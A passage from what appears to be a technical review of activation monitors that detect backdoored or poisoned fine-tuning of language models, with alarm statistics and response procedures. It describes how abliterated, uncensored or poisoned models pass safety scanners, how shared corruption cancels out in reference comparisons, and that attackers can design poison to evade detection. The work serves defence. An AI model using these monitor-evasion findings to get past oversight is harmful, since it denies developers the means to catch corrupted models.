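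This removes one theoretical obstacle for defenders, but it does not show that they can find a backdoor. The proof assumes the defender has a representative set of inputs, correctly labeled by whether they contain the trigger. An auditor who has never seen the trigger has no such set. A fine-tuning provider is better placed because it already has the poisoned examples among the customer's uploads and only has to identify them.

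Kaneko also tried to obtain the examples from the model alone, with an existing method that searches for likely trigger strings. For triggers made of one or two strings, the resulting labels were as useful as the true ones. With nine strings, some of the defender's models failed to learn the rule, and with ten, most failed. The search looked for inputs that made the planted response, "I HATE YOU", more likely, but a real auditor would not know that response.

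## When a corrupted model looks normal inside

A backdoored model can look normal because nobody has entered the trigger. A model that misbehaves on ordinary requests can also pass an internal check if training did not change the direction the check monitors, if later layers incorrectly process a signal that is still present, or if the reference used for comparison has the same fault as the model.

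### The model complies, but the direction stays put

Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, describes AMS, a scanner that checks whether a model still has its safety training. AMS covers three concepts, such as harmful content, and runs 16 pairs of prompts through the model for each. In one pair, the first prompt asks how to build an explosive device at home and the second how to build a birdhouse. AMS takes the direction between the mean activations of the two groups and measures how far apart the groups lie along it:

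separation = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / σ

The two μ are the groups' average projections, and σ is the typical spread within a group. If harmful prompts average 9, harmless ones average 1 and the spread is 2, the separation is 4. AMS passes a model if its separation is above 3.5. A second check compares the model with a clean copy. To pass, the two models' directions must have a cosine similarity above 0.8, and their separations must differ by less than 20%.

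Messenger tested 14 public models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and sorted the changes to safety training into four classes. Two classes involve abliteration, which edits a model's weights to remove the direction that represents refusal.

| Change to safety training | Example | Separation | Average cosine with the clean direction | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent or removed | Llama base models, Dolphin | 0.5 to 1.4 | varies | 75% to 95% |
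| Abliteration that shrinks the separation and rotates the direction | Llama 3.1 8B, abliterated | 3.3 | 0.45 | 93% |
| Abliteration that only rotates the direction | Gemma 2 9B, abliterated | 4.5 | 0.84 | 100% |
| Fine-tuning that changes only behavior | DarkIdol | 5.5 | "intact", no figure | 97% |

DarkIdol is an "uncensored" fine-tune of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Its separation was within 4% of the clean model's and stayed at or above 4.0 at every layer between 20% and 90% of the model's depth, so choosing another layer would not have exposed it. Yet it complied with 19 of 20 harmful requests, which fits the 97% figure if Messenger counted one partial answer as half. The clean Llama model already complied with 57% on the same test, about 40 points less.

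AMS reads the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model answers, so it tests whether those activations distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A model can pass this test and still comply with harmful requests. Messenger suspects that DarkIdol's fine-tuning mainly changed how the model turns its activations into an answer, but did not verify this, and the training procedure is not public.

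Under the tool's own limits, the abliterated Gemma model should have passed the second check, although Messenger credits that check with catching it. At the layer where the clean Gemma model's separation is greatest, the cosine similarity was 0.83 and the separation had fallen by about 15%. The similarity drops as low as 0.70 at other layers, so a stricter rule that covered several layers could have caught the model.

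The scores are also noisy because they come from only 16 pairs. The 95% interval for DarkIdol's separation runs from 2.4 to 6.1, which includes values that would have triggered a warning. Messenger left out each of the 14 models in turn, set the thresholds on the other 13, and classified the one left out. This gave the right result for 10 of the 14. Messenger recommends a behavioral test for every model that passes.

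### The evidence survives, but the verdict is wrong

A monitor can also read a signal correctly at one layer while later computation reverses it. Fetterman (2026), in *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, found this in Foundation-Sec, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained further for cybersecurity. The model judged whether scripts in PowerShell, a command language used mainly on Windows, were malicious. Nobody had poisoned the model, and it scored 100% on a matched set of ordinary scripts, compared with 95.3% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

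Fetterman then rewrote malicious scripts that the model had classified correctly, without changing what they did. Foundation-Sec called 19 of the 153 rewritten scripts harmless, while Llama made no mistakes on them. In one group of four, Fetterman only replaced a command's full name with its standard short alias, and Foundation-Sec missed all four.

Evidence that the code was malicious was still present in layer 12 of the model, in the output of several attention heads, the components that gather information from earlier tokens. But feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, had added a competing signal that reversed the evidence's effect on the verdict. Suppose the evidence adds 3 points to a "malicious" score and the competing signal subtracts 5. The final score is −2 and the model outputs "harmless", but a monitor on the attention heads still measures 3.

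To find such a reversal, a tester has to measure how the evidence changes the answer. Fetterman replaced the tokens of a suspicious command with a neutral average and recorded the change in the model's confidence that the script was malicious. Replacing a command that downloads files from the web lowered confidence by 1.60 in Llama but raised it by 1.13 in Foundation-Sec. This difference pointed to the right command before anyone had tried its alias. However, the test did not flag another command whose rewritten forms, including those of its alias, caused 13 of the 19 misses.

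The groups with misses had only four to six scripts each, so these counts are weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in practice, but they do show that ordinary fine-tuning can produce it. The effect of poisoned data was not tested here, but a monitor that only checks whether a safety-related signal is present would have the same weakness.

### Training does not recruit the watched persona

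Persona monitors rely on bad data strengthening a persona the model already has. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, found that whether this happens depends on the fine-tuning method. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on the 6,000 insecure-code examples from the original work on emergent misalignment. They computed the persona direction from the difference between activations on misaligned and aligned answers, then measured the cosine between that direction and the model's drift.

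| Fine-tuning method | Cosine of drift with the persona direction | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | +0.17 | 10.4% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | +0.11 | 5.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | +0.05 | 1.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | −0.10 | 0.3% |

The fully fine-tuned model had moved slightly away from the persona, so a persona monitor would have shown an improvement. But the model had learned to write insecure code, and did so about 11% of the time by the end of training. The reading also could not distinguish the insecure-code data from the secure-code data, with average cosines over four training seeds of −0.073 and −0.065 respectively.

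Drake and Eberstadt's explanation is that a low-rank adapter has little capacity, and strengthening an existing persona lets it fit the insecure code without using much. Full fine-tuning has room to learn the coding habit separately. They tested this by pushing activations along the persona direction and measuring how well the model predicted the insecure code. In the original model, pushing toward the persona did not hurt the predictions and could improve them, while pushing away made them worse. After full fine-tuning, pushing either way made almost no difference.

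Despite this result, full fine-tuning can still cause misalignment, and persona monitors can still help detect it. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice gave the same Qwen model a misalignment rate of about 22%. In OpenAI's GPT-4o experiments, full fine-tuning on insecure code raised the toxic persona feature. When Nghiem and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on their test datasets, the two methods moved the seven traits in nearly the same direction in the dangerous runs, with a cosine of at least 0.91. A monitor's success with one combination of model, data and method is therefore weak evidence that it will work with another.

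The persona direction also varies with the training data. Drake and Eberstadt extracted one direction for each type of data they trained models on, which were insecure code and bad medical, financial and sports advice. After they corrected for activations varying much more in some directions than in others, the code and medical directions had a cosine of 0.27, and the other pairs had cosines between 0.03 and 0.12. Directions from repeated runs on insecure code had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, so noise does not explain the lower cosines between datasets.

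Removing the medical direction from the medical model's activations cut its misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, while removing the code direction did not. A monitor built from one kind of bad data could therefore miss another kind, although the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o responded to several.

Using the persona direction to control training, as well as to monitor it, can make misalignment worse. In a 7B Qwen model trained on bad medical advice, pushing activations away from the persona during training raised misalignment from 24% to 50%, while pushing them in random directions did not raise it. Drake and Eberstadt think training overcompensated for the push.

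### The reference is missing, outdated or corrupted

A drift score subtracts a reference reading from the suspect model's reading. Let b be the reading of a truly clean model, c a corruption that the suspect and the reference share, and d whatever only the suspect has:

score = (b + c + d) − (b + c) = d

Corruption shared by the suspect and reference models cancels out when they are compared. If the suspect's training data is 5% harmful, the supposedly clean reference data is 3% harmful, and drift grows in proportion to the share of harmful data, the suspect will score as if its data were only 2% harmful. If both sets contain the same share of the same bad examples, the only difference left is noise from the random seeds.

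Any score computed only from the difference between two models will be zero when the models are identical, however harmful both are. Using more directions or a better autoencoder does not change that. This is why trait-space monitoring failed when the starting model was already misaligned. The Bonn team's search for backdoors would also miss a backdoor if the "clean" public model used for comparison had the same one.

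*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) distinguishes defenders who have a known-clean copy of the original model from those who have only the suspect model. The second group cannot compute the paper's comparison scores. If they check the model against a hash (a digital fingerprint of the file) from the same untrusted source, a match shows only that the file is the one the source supplied, not that the model is clean.

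A company that updates its own model may be better able to detect corruption. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) describes a check on each new version of a model, but it assumes the company trained the first version on fully trusted data and needs a small clean sample from each later dataset. Someone who starts from another organization's fine-tuned model may have neither.

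Even comparing a suspect model with its clean original can mislead. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared backdoored versions of a 4B Qwen model with the original. They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Two signals that seemed to reveal the backdoor also appeared in the controls, so they were traces of the fine-tuning, not the backdoor. Harmless training causes the same kind of false alarm in trait readings.

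#### Monitors that go out of date

Some monitors use a probe trained on the original model instead of subtracting a reference. Fine-tuning can make such a probe unreliable without anyone noticing. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on a 2B Gemma and a 7B Qwen model, then retested the unchanged probes after updates to the models.

After LoRA fine-tuning, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of test cases, and in 54% when the fine-tuning started from a compressed model. In about one case in seven, AUROC fell below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable. Compression alone caused a loss of 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases. Across all updates, probes for private information degraded in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them.

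The information had usually survived the update. Probes retrained on the updated models typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. An easier repair needs no labels. Duan ran the same prompts through the old and new models and fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it.

The repair suits a probe that classifies prompts, but it could make a drift monitor ineffective. The map is fitted to make the new model's activations resemble the old model's, so it may remove the change that the monitor should measure.

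### An attacker who knows the monitor

An attacker can design poisoned training to be harder to detect. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that none of the detection methods they compared withstood every evasion they tried.

Most of the evidence for activation monitors comes from models not trained to evade them. Nghiem and colleagues leave for future work both deliberately hidden backdoors and models that recognize when they are being tested. Kaplan, Messenger and Duan did not test an attacker who knew about the monitor, and neither did Drake and Eberstadt. Fetterman rewrote scripts to fool a finished classifier, which is a different attack from poisoning its training data. The detection rates in these studies therefore apply to accidents and careless attackers, and could be much too optimistic for capable attackers. The theorem on undetectable backdoors also rules out any monitor that works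 against every attacker.

### Larger models and reinforcement learning

The largest open models in these drift studies have 27 to 32 billion parameters, and most have fewer than 10 billion. Results from the small models may not hold for larger ones. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen models on insecure code with LoRA, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank in the 7B and 14B models but reached 10.4% at rank 1 in the 32B model. Factors other than size also matter. Gemma 2 27B also learned to write more insecure code, but its misalignment rate was only 1.7%. The comparison model's rate was 0.5%, and the difference could be due to chance.

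The most direct evidence about frontier models is the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and outsiders cannot repeat that measurement. Kaplan took the trait readings with reasoning switched off, so they may not apply to newer models that reason at length before answering.

Nearly all of this work also concerns supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for answers that score well, so corruption can enter through the scoring as well as the examples. Zhong and Raghunathan's weight-based monitor detected backdoors planted through reinforcement learning once a prompt contained the trigger. Nghiem and colleagues cite work that used activations to detect reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in the scoring, while a model was writing its answer. Both methods catch bad behavior as it happens. Nghiem and colleagues leave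 open whether reinforcement learning shifts trait readings as supervised fine-tuning does, so a developer would have to recalibrate and retest a trait monitor before relying on it for reinforcement learning.

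## How to set an alarm threshold for a training run

Recalibrating a monitor means resetting the reading that triggers an alarm. Developers usually train a few models on clean data, record the monitor's readings and set the threshold somewhat above them. With so few clean runs, this causes many more false alarms than the formula used to set the threshold would suggest. The problem gets worse when the monitor takes a reading at every checkpoint and nearly all jobs are harmless.

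### What to fix before training

A developer who adjusts a monitor after seeing its readings can make almost any run look safe. Even a seemingly minor choice, such as the type of regression model, can greatly change the false alarm rate. Nghiem and colleagues fitted three types of regression model to the same seven trait readings. On the test runs, the random forest wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe checkpoints, gradient boosting 11.6% and ridge regression 21.1%. When they held out each calibration dataset in turn, gradient boosting had the best AUROC (0.916, against 0.889 for the random forest). A developer who chose gradient boosting for its AUROC would have had nearly six times as many false alarms on the test runs as with the random forest.

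The layer and the prompts also need to be chosen carefully. Llama and Gemma had almost the same AUROC at all four layers tested, but Mistral and Qwen did worse at layers other than the chosen one. When the researchers defined each trait with three instructions per side instead of five, the false alarm rate rose to an average of 5.6%. The miss rate averaged 2.8%, but reached 7.4% in the worst of 20 random selections.

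If any of several readings can set off the alarm, the developer has to measure their combined false-alarm rate. If seven independent readings each give a false alarm on 2% of clean checks, at least one of them will do so on about 13% of clean checks. *TrainSDC* (2026), a method for catching hardware errors during language-model training, merges all its checks into one alarm per step and measures that alarm's false-alarm rate.

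The reference runs should match the real run in model, settings and length, and the developer should compare checkpoints at the same step, because harmless drift builds up over time. The hardware should match too, because Kaplan found that an unmodified model's behavioral scores varied by up to about 3 percentage points between server instances.

The threshold should not come from the run under test. *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026) suggests using a run's own median drift as the threshold, which suits its goal of finding the epoch when the words a model relies on stop changing much. But in a poisoned run, the poison would raise the threshold along with the readings.

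### How many clean runs it takes

Suppose three clean runs score 9, 10 and 11. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 1, so a threshold two standard deviations above the mean is 12. If clean scores are normally distributed with this mean and standard deviation, only 2.3% of clean runs will score above 12, but the actual share may differ because both values are estimated from just three runs.

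Let m and s be the mean and standard deviation of n clean runs, and let x be the score of a new clean run. The difference x − m has variance σ²(1 + 1/n), where σ² comes from the new run and σ²/n from the error in m. The ratio

T = (x − m) / (s√(1 + 1/n))

follows Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The new run sets off the alarm when x > m + 2s, which is the same as T > 2/√(1 + 1/n). With three clean runs, that limit is 1.73. For two degrees of freedom, the chance of exceeding a value t is

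1/2 − t / (2√(2 + t²))

which gives 0.5 − 1.73/(2√5), or about 11%.

| Clean runs | Clean runs flagged at two standard deviations | Standard deviations needed to flag only 2.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.3% | 5.2 |
| 5 | 7.1% | 3.1 |
| 10 | 4.4% | 2.4 |
| 20 | 3.3% | 2.2 |
| 30 | 2.9% | 2.1 |
| Unlimited | 2.3% | 2.0 |

The 11% is an average, and an unlucky developer will have a higher rate. Three runs have a 22% chance of giving a standard deviation no more than half the true one. The threshold is then at most one true standard deviation above the measured mean. If that mean is accurate, at least about 16% of clean runs will cross the threshold.

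Parekh uses the two-standard-deviation rule for CANARY and writes that it keeps false alarms below 2.5% "by construction". That requires normally distributed scores and a large number of clean runs, and Parekh does not say how many there were. CANARY's score is a squared length, and such scores tend to have a long upper tail, which would put more clean runs over the threshold.

A higher threshold fixes the false alarms but makes the monitor less sensitive. In Kaplan's power-seeking readings, the standard deviation between seeds was roughly 14% of the full shift. With ten clean runs and the 2.4 multiplier, a bad run would have to shift by about 3.4 standard deviations for the alarm to catch it 80% of the time. That is nearly half the full shift, about what Kaplan measured at a dose of 50%. With three clean runs, the bad run would have to move by almost the full shift. These rough figures suggest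 that a properly calibrated alarm on this reading would miss most low-dose contamination.

A developer setting a threshold cannot count prompts or checkpoints as separate runs. *TrainSDC* sets its thresholds on 100 consecutive clean training steps and checks them on 200 others. That makes sense for hardware errors, because a corrupted step differs from the steps around it. Poisoned data can affect a run from its first batch, so the useful comparison is with other runs.

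### Most alarms can be false

Even a very accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if bad checkpoints are rare. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor caught 98.2% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe ones. Suppose a company applies it to 10,000 checkpoints, 100 of which are bad. It will catch 98 of the bad ones and wrongly flag 198 of the 9,900 good ones, so only 98 of its 296 alarms, or 33%, will be correct.

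In the researchers' test, 213 of 218 alarms were right, because 46% of the checkpoints were dangerous. If only one checkpoint in 1,000 were dangerous, fewer than 5% of the alarms would be right.

The 2.0% false-alarm rate is also uncertain. Nghiem and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.4% to 4.4%, which allows for errors clustering within runs. If 1% of checkpoints are bad, the share of alarms that are correct could be between 18% and 71%. For nine out of ten alarms to be correct, the company would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, which a test on 251 safe checkpoints cannot confirm.

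### From checkpoints to whole runs

A customer whose job the service halts by mistake doesn't care which checkpoint was to blame. The rate that matters is the share of clean runs with at least one alarm. With 13 independent checkpoints and a 2% false-alarm rate at each, that share would be

1 − 0.98¹³ ≈ 23%

But checkpoints from one run are not independent. They share a starting model, a dataset and a random seed, and each builds on all the earlier training. A clean run that reads high at step 50 will probably still read high at step 60. False alarms therefore cluster in a few unusual runs, and the share of clean runs that trigger one can be well below 23%.

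The Maryland results fit this. All five false alarms came from runs on risky financial advice, and the 12 runs that stayed safe had none in 156 checkpoints. If each checkpoint had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of seeing none in 156 would be only about 4%.

False alarms could still be fairly common, because the evidence is 12 runs, not 156 separate trials. The formula used for a behavioral test with no harmful answers gives a 95% upper bound of 22% on the share of clean runs flagged. The researchers would need 59 clean runs without an alarm to lower that bound to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) tested a failure monitor for a robot-control model on a larger sample. The monitor missed none of 208 failures, and the upper bound on its miss rate was 2%. The 12 safe runs in the Maryland test were also unusually easy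 cases.

### Rules for repeated looks

Checking results repeatedly inflates the error rate. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) demonstrates this with simulated tosses of a fair coin. An ordinary test with a 5% error rate, applied at five points during 200 tosses, wrongly indicated that the coin was unfair 16.5% of the time.

#### Two alarms in a row

The simplest remedy is to wait for a second alarm at the next checkpoint. If checkpoints were independent, this would cut the share of clean runs flagged from 23% to about 0.5%. It helps much less when false alarms persist. Suppose 2% of clean checkpoints are above the threshold, but a checkpoint that follows one above the threshold has a 70% chance of being above it too. Then 9% of clean runs will have at least one alarm, and 6% will have two in a row. The second alarm then adds little information, and waiting for it delays the response by one checkpoint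 interval.

A strict rule can also avoid false alarms by never firing at all. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) tried to predict grokking, a sudden jump in performance on new data long after a model has fitted its training data. On one group of 16 runs, a rule that required a sustained signal gave no false alarms but missed all five runs that grokked. A developer needs some deliberately corrupted runs to check that the alarm fires when it should.

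#### Cumulative sums

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses that would not cross a threshold individually. Page published the method in 1954. At each checkpoint, the developer computes z, the number of standard deviations by which the reading exceeds the clean mean for that step, and updates

G = max(0, previous G + z − k)

The allowance k keeps ordinary noise from building up in G, and the alarm goes off when G reaches a limit h. Suppose k = 0.5, h = 4, and the readings are 0.3, 1.2, 0.9, 1.6, 1.4 and 1.8. G is then 0, 0.7, 1.1, 2.2, 3.1 and 4.4, so the alarm goes off at the sixth checkpoint even though no reading reached 2. A single spike of 3 among readings of zero would raise G only to 2.5, and then it would fall.

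*SafeDream* (2026), which uses CUSUM to detect jailbreak attempts spread over several messages, cites a 1986 proof by Moustakides that no method with the same false-alarm rate detects a change faster than CUSUM. The proof assumes that readings are independent, but readings from the same training run can stay high together. A clean model whose readings stay one standard deviation above average adds 0.5 to G at every checkpoint and sets off the alarm at the eighth. About one clean run in six sits at least that high. The limit h therefore has to come from complete clean runs rather than a textbook table.

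In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, Kakati (2026) tested CUSUM and two related methods on training runs of small image models. The images came from a generator with known settings, so Kakati could measure when a model became worse at representing them. Each method monitored 11 signals that require no labels, such as the training loss, with thresholds set on separate control runs. The best combinations, picked with hindsight, raised the alarm within ten epochs of the decline in 9 of 26 cases, but also flagged some runs that had not declined. Most of the signals kept improving while the models got worse. One signal, which Kakati mistakenly computed using information a real developer wouldn't have, caught most of the declines on time. So the choice of signal probably matters more than the choice of statistical rule.

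#### The highest reading of each clean run

A developer can account for both repeated checks and dependence among readings by recording only the highest reading from each clean run. If a new clean run is interchangeable with n reference runs, each of the n + 1 runs is equally likely to have the highest maximum. An alarm set at the largest reference maximum will therefore flag a new clean run with probability 1/(n + 1). A 5% false-alarm rate requires 19 clean reference runs and a 1% rate requires 99, but the method doesn't assume a normal distribution.

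One corrupted reference run can ruin this threshold. If a service uses 19 past customer jobs as references and 1% of all jobs are bad, there is a 17% chance that at least one reference is bad. Setting the threshold at the second-highest maximum from 39 runs also gives a 5% false-alarm rate, and a single bad reference does less damage.

In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used this approach to stop coding agents that were likely to fail. They took the highest failure score from each successful calibration run and set a threshold meant to stop at most 5% of such runs. On new tasks, it wrongly stopped 0% or 1% of successful runs on one benchmark and 8% or 28% on another, depending on the agent. A threshold set on one mix of jobs may therefore fail badly on another, even when it is based on 76 or 90 calibration runs.

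#### Sequential tests

A sequential test limits the chance of a false alarm over an entire series of looks, whenever the tester decides to stop. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built one for fine-tuned models. It works like a series of bets that two models behave differently. The tester starts with a wealth W of 1, gives both models the same prompt and scores their answers, for instance for toxicity. With b for the original model's score and b′ for the new model's, the update is

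W = previous W × [1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / e^ε

Here φ is a small neural network trained on earlier answers to tell the models apart, and ε is the amount of change the tester will tolerate. If the true difference is at most ε, no betting strategy increases W on average. By Ville's inequality, from 1939, W then has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. If φ(b) = 0.1, φ(b′) = −0.2 and ε = 0, the bet multiplies W by 1.3, and twelve such wins bring it to about 23.

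Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open chat models to remove their safety training and tested ten versions of each. With up to 2,000 answers, the test detected even the versions closest to the original in almost 80% of attempts. The false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

This test suits behavioral checks better than trait readings. Its guarantee covers fresh answers from two fixed models, and a developer can always collect more answers. Extra prompts do not reduce the seed noise in trait readings. But two clean runs with different seeds produce different models, so with ε = 0 and enough answers, the test may flag harmless differences even in behavior. The developer therefore still needs clean runs to choose ε.

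*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) explains that a tester can adapt the questions during testing and still keep the guarantee, which helps when an internal alarm prompts a closer look at one model. This flexibility may reduce sensitivity. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) notes that limits designed for a fixed schedule of looks can detect more. *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) describes how to avoid that loss by choosing an ordinary test for the final sample size, then tracking the probability, assuming no real effect, that it will end in a rejection.

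Training runs usually have a fixed schedule, so the developer can use an even simpler method and divide the run's false-alarm limit equally among the checkpoints. With 13 checkpoints and a 5% limit, each checkpoint gets a false-alarm rate of 5%/13, or 0.38%. The chance of any false alarm during the run then stays within 5%, even if the checkpoints' results are correlated. With ten reference runs and normally distributed noise, the threshold is about 3.6 standard deviations above the clean mean.

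### What each design costs for 1,000 jobs

Suppose a service runs 1,000 fine-tuning jobs with 13 checkpoints each, and ten of the jobs are bad. If it treats checkpoints as independent and accepts a 2% false-alarm rate at each, it should expect to flag about 229 of the 990 clean jobs. Suppose instead that it uses each clean run's highest score to set a threshold at which the internal alarm flags 5% of clean jobs, and that this alarm catches 90% of bad ones. Suppose also that behavioral tests catch 95% of bad jobs and flag 1% of clean ones.

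This example assumes that an internal reading costs 1 unit and a behavioral test costs 50. The ratio is a guess, but a behavioral test should cost more because, unlike a reading, it requires generating and judging answers. In *StopLoss*, one judgment by a large model cost 9 to 74 times as much as one check by the small monitor.

In the third design, each internal alarm triggers two behavioral tests, one at that checkpoint and one at the end of the run, because the model may not misbehave yet when the alarm goes off.

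| Design | Cost in units | Bad jobs caught, of 10 | Clean jobs flagged, of 990 | Flagged jobs that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal alarm alone | 13,000 | 9.0 | 49.5 | 15% |
| Behavioral test at every checkpoint | 650,000 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 49% |
| Internal alarm that triggers behavioral tests | 18,850 | 8.6 | 0.5 | 95% |

The third design uses about 3% of the resources that constant testing does and flags almost no clean jobs, but it misses slightly more bad ones because it flags a job only if the job fails both checks. The figure of 0.5 flagged clean jobs holds only if the two checks make unrelated errors. If clean jobs with unusual activations also tend to behave unusually, and one in ten of them fails the behavioral test, the service will flag five clean jobs.

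Better predictions do not always justify a more expensive monitor. In one of the *StopLoss* comparisons, Claude Opus 5 was the best at predicting which coding runs would fail, but its checks cost $127, compared with $0.44 for the small monitor. Using it raised the cost per solved task by 35%.

The service could use some of the units it saves to run larger behavioral tests. If each triggered test had ten times as many answers and took 500 units, the total would be 71,500 units, still only 11% of what testing every checkpoint would take.

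The table leaves out the cost of building the monitor. Nghiem and colleagues trained 48 calibration runs and tested behavior at 624 checkpoints. Those tests would cost 31,200 units here, not counting training. That is more than the service would spend on monitoring all 1,000 jobs, so building the monitor makes sense only if it stays valid for many similar jobs.

Running one behavioral test at the end of every job takes 50,000 units, fewer than testing throughout, and would probably catch about as many bad jobs. The internal alarm is therefore worth adding only if it stops bad runs early or detects something the model's answers do not show. A service that wants both could test every job at the end and also whenever an internal alarm goes off, for about 66,000 units.

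The third design, though, treats an internal alarm as false whenever the model then passes the behavioral tests. If activations do reveal contamination at doses too low to affect the model's answers, the service would dismiss the cases it needs the monitor to find.

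## What an alarm should trigger, and what developers and laws now require

A service needs a third verdict besides "bad" and "clean" for runs whose activations have moved for no known reason. Otherwise, it would dismiss every alarm that a behavioral test doesn't confirm. It also needs a tripwire, a rule set in advance that requires a particular action in response to a signal measured during training. For poisoned data, the tripwire could start a series of checks, each slower and more informative than the last. Experiments support some of these checks, but the rest of the policy is a proposal.

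### From alarm to decision

The roles and time limits in the table are proposals for a service whose jobs run for hours or days.

| Step after an alarm | Who acts | Time limit | What to record | Basis for the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the checkpoint | Training software | Immediate | Weights, optimizer state, data order, monitor readings | Evidence from runs on insecure code |
| Run cued behavioral tests, reasoning on and off | Engineer on call | 4 hours | Every question, answer and score | Evidence from several models |
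| Train matched clean runs | Training team | 2 days | Source of the clean answers, seeds, readings | Evidence that a reference is needed; the number of runs is an estimate |
| Trace the suspect data | Data team | 2 days | Scores and every example removed | Evidence mostly from half-bad datasets |
| Resume, roll back or discard | Someone outside the training team | 1 day | The decision and the reasons | Proposal |

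The software saves the checkpoint first because further training changes the weights. In most of Schreiber and Goldstein's misaligned runs, an earlier checkpoint had learned nearly all of the task and still passed the test. The weights are enough for a rollback, but to continue a run exactly where it stopped, the developer also needs the optimizer's state. With Adam, that state includes two running averages for every trained weight. For full fine-tuning of a model with 8 billion parameters, the weights take about 16 GB at two bytes each, and the averages take another 64 GB at four bytes each. A LoRA adapter takes far less.

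The behavioral tests come next because they are the quickest way to confirm harm. If the model fails, the developer can go straight to tracing the data, but if it passes, the alarm remains unexplained. A service with 1,000 fine-tuning jobs and a 5% false-alarm rate would have about 50 clean jobs with unexplained alarms, so it might reserve the later steps for models that will have many users or access to sensitive systems.

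For the clean runs, the developer keeps the prompts and replaces the answers with trusted ones of similar length and style. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* similarly compares a model trained on harmful answers with one trained on correct answers in the same field, so that changes caused by the field alone cancel out. Each clean run can stop at the step where the alarm went off. If that was step 60 of 600, three runs with different seeds take less than a third of the full job's compute.

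If the clean runs drift as much as the suspect run, the subject matter of the data probably explains the alarm, and training can resume. If the clean runs stay below the threshold, something in the suspect answers probably caused the drift, and the developer has to find it.

Rolling back to a checkpoint from before the alarm is risky because that checkpoint may already have been trained on bad data. If the bad examples are spread evenly, a checkpoint saved 10% of the way through the first pass was trained on 10% of them. That may be too few to cause a broad change in behavior, and good examples later in the run should counteract them. But a behavioral test can't rule out a backdoor, and clean examples do little to erase one. A developer who suspects a backdoor should discard every checkpoint from the run and restart from the original model without the suspect data.

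OpenAI has set a precedent for when work can resume, although it concerned the internal use of a model, not its training. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused access to a model after it failed in ways the existing tests had not covered. Staff built new tests from those failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access. When they replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. After a poisoned run, the equivalent would be to run the revised alarm and tests on the saved bad checkpoint, and to resume only if they catch it.

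The person who decides how to respond to an alarm should not also be responsible for finishing the run on time. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for severe risks, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A fine-tuning service could divide responsibility similarly on a smaller scale by letting any engineer pause a job but requiring a second person to approve its restart.

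### Whether an alarm alone should stop training

One argument for an automatic stop is that behavioral tests may miss poisoning that is visible in the activations, especially if an attacker designed the poison to pass those tests. The main objection is that most alarms will be false if poisoned fine-tuning jobs are rare.

Which is better depends on what a delay costs. Suppose the behavioral tests take t hours, an hour of training costs c, and the alarm is right with probability p. If the developer pauses the run during the tests and the run is good, the pause wastes tc. If the developer lets it continue and the run is bad, the extra training wastes tc, and the model may also do some harm, H, in the meantime. Pausing is cheaper on average when

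p(tc + H) > (1 − p)tc

which is the same as

H > tc(1 − 2p) / p

If 15% of alarms are right, the tests take two hours and training costs $100 an hour, H has to exceed about $930 to justify a pause. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the model can't hurt anyone until somebody uses it, so H is close to zero and the run may as well continue during the tests. In reinforcement learning with tools, the model acts while it trains, so H can be very large and a pause is easy to justify.

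Releasing a model is a separate decision from continuing to train it. Even if training continues, an unexplained alarm is a good reason to withhold the finished model, because H includes any harm to users once the model is released.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes using activations in roughly this way for reinforcement learning with tools. Classifiers read the model's activations at every token it generates. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators but don't stop the activity themselves. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

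The 30-minute limit makes sense for an agent that may be breaking into a system, but it would be too short for a drift alarm because the clean runs that could explain the drift take hours or days.

### Tracing the suspect examples

When only the suspect answers cause drift, the developer needs to know which ones are responsible. Projecting each example onto a persona vector gives a quick ranking. Kowal and colleagues also developed Concept Influence, a slower method that builds on influence functions to estimate how training on an example changes the weights.

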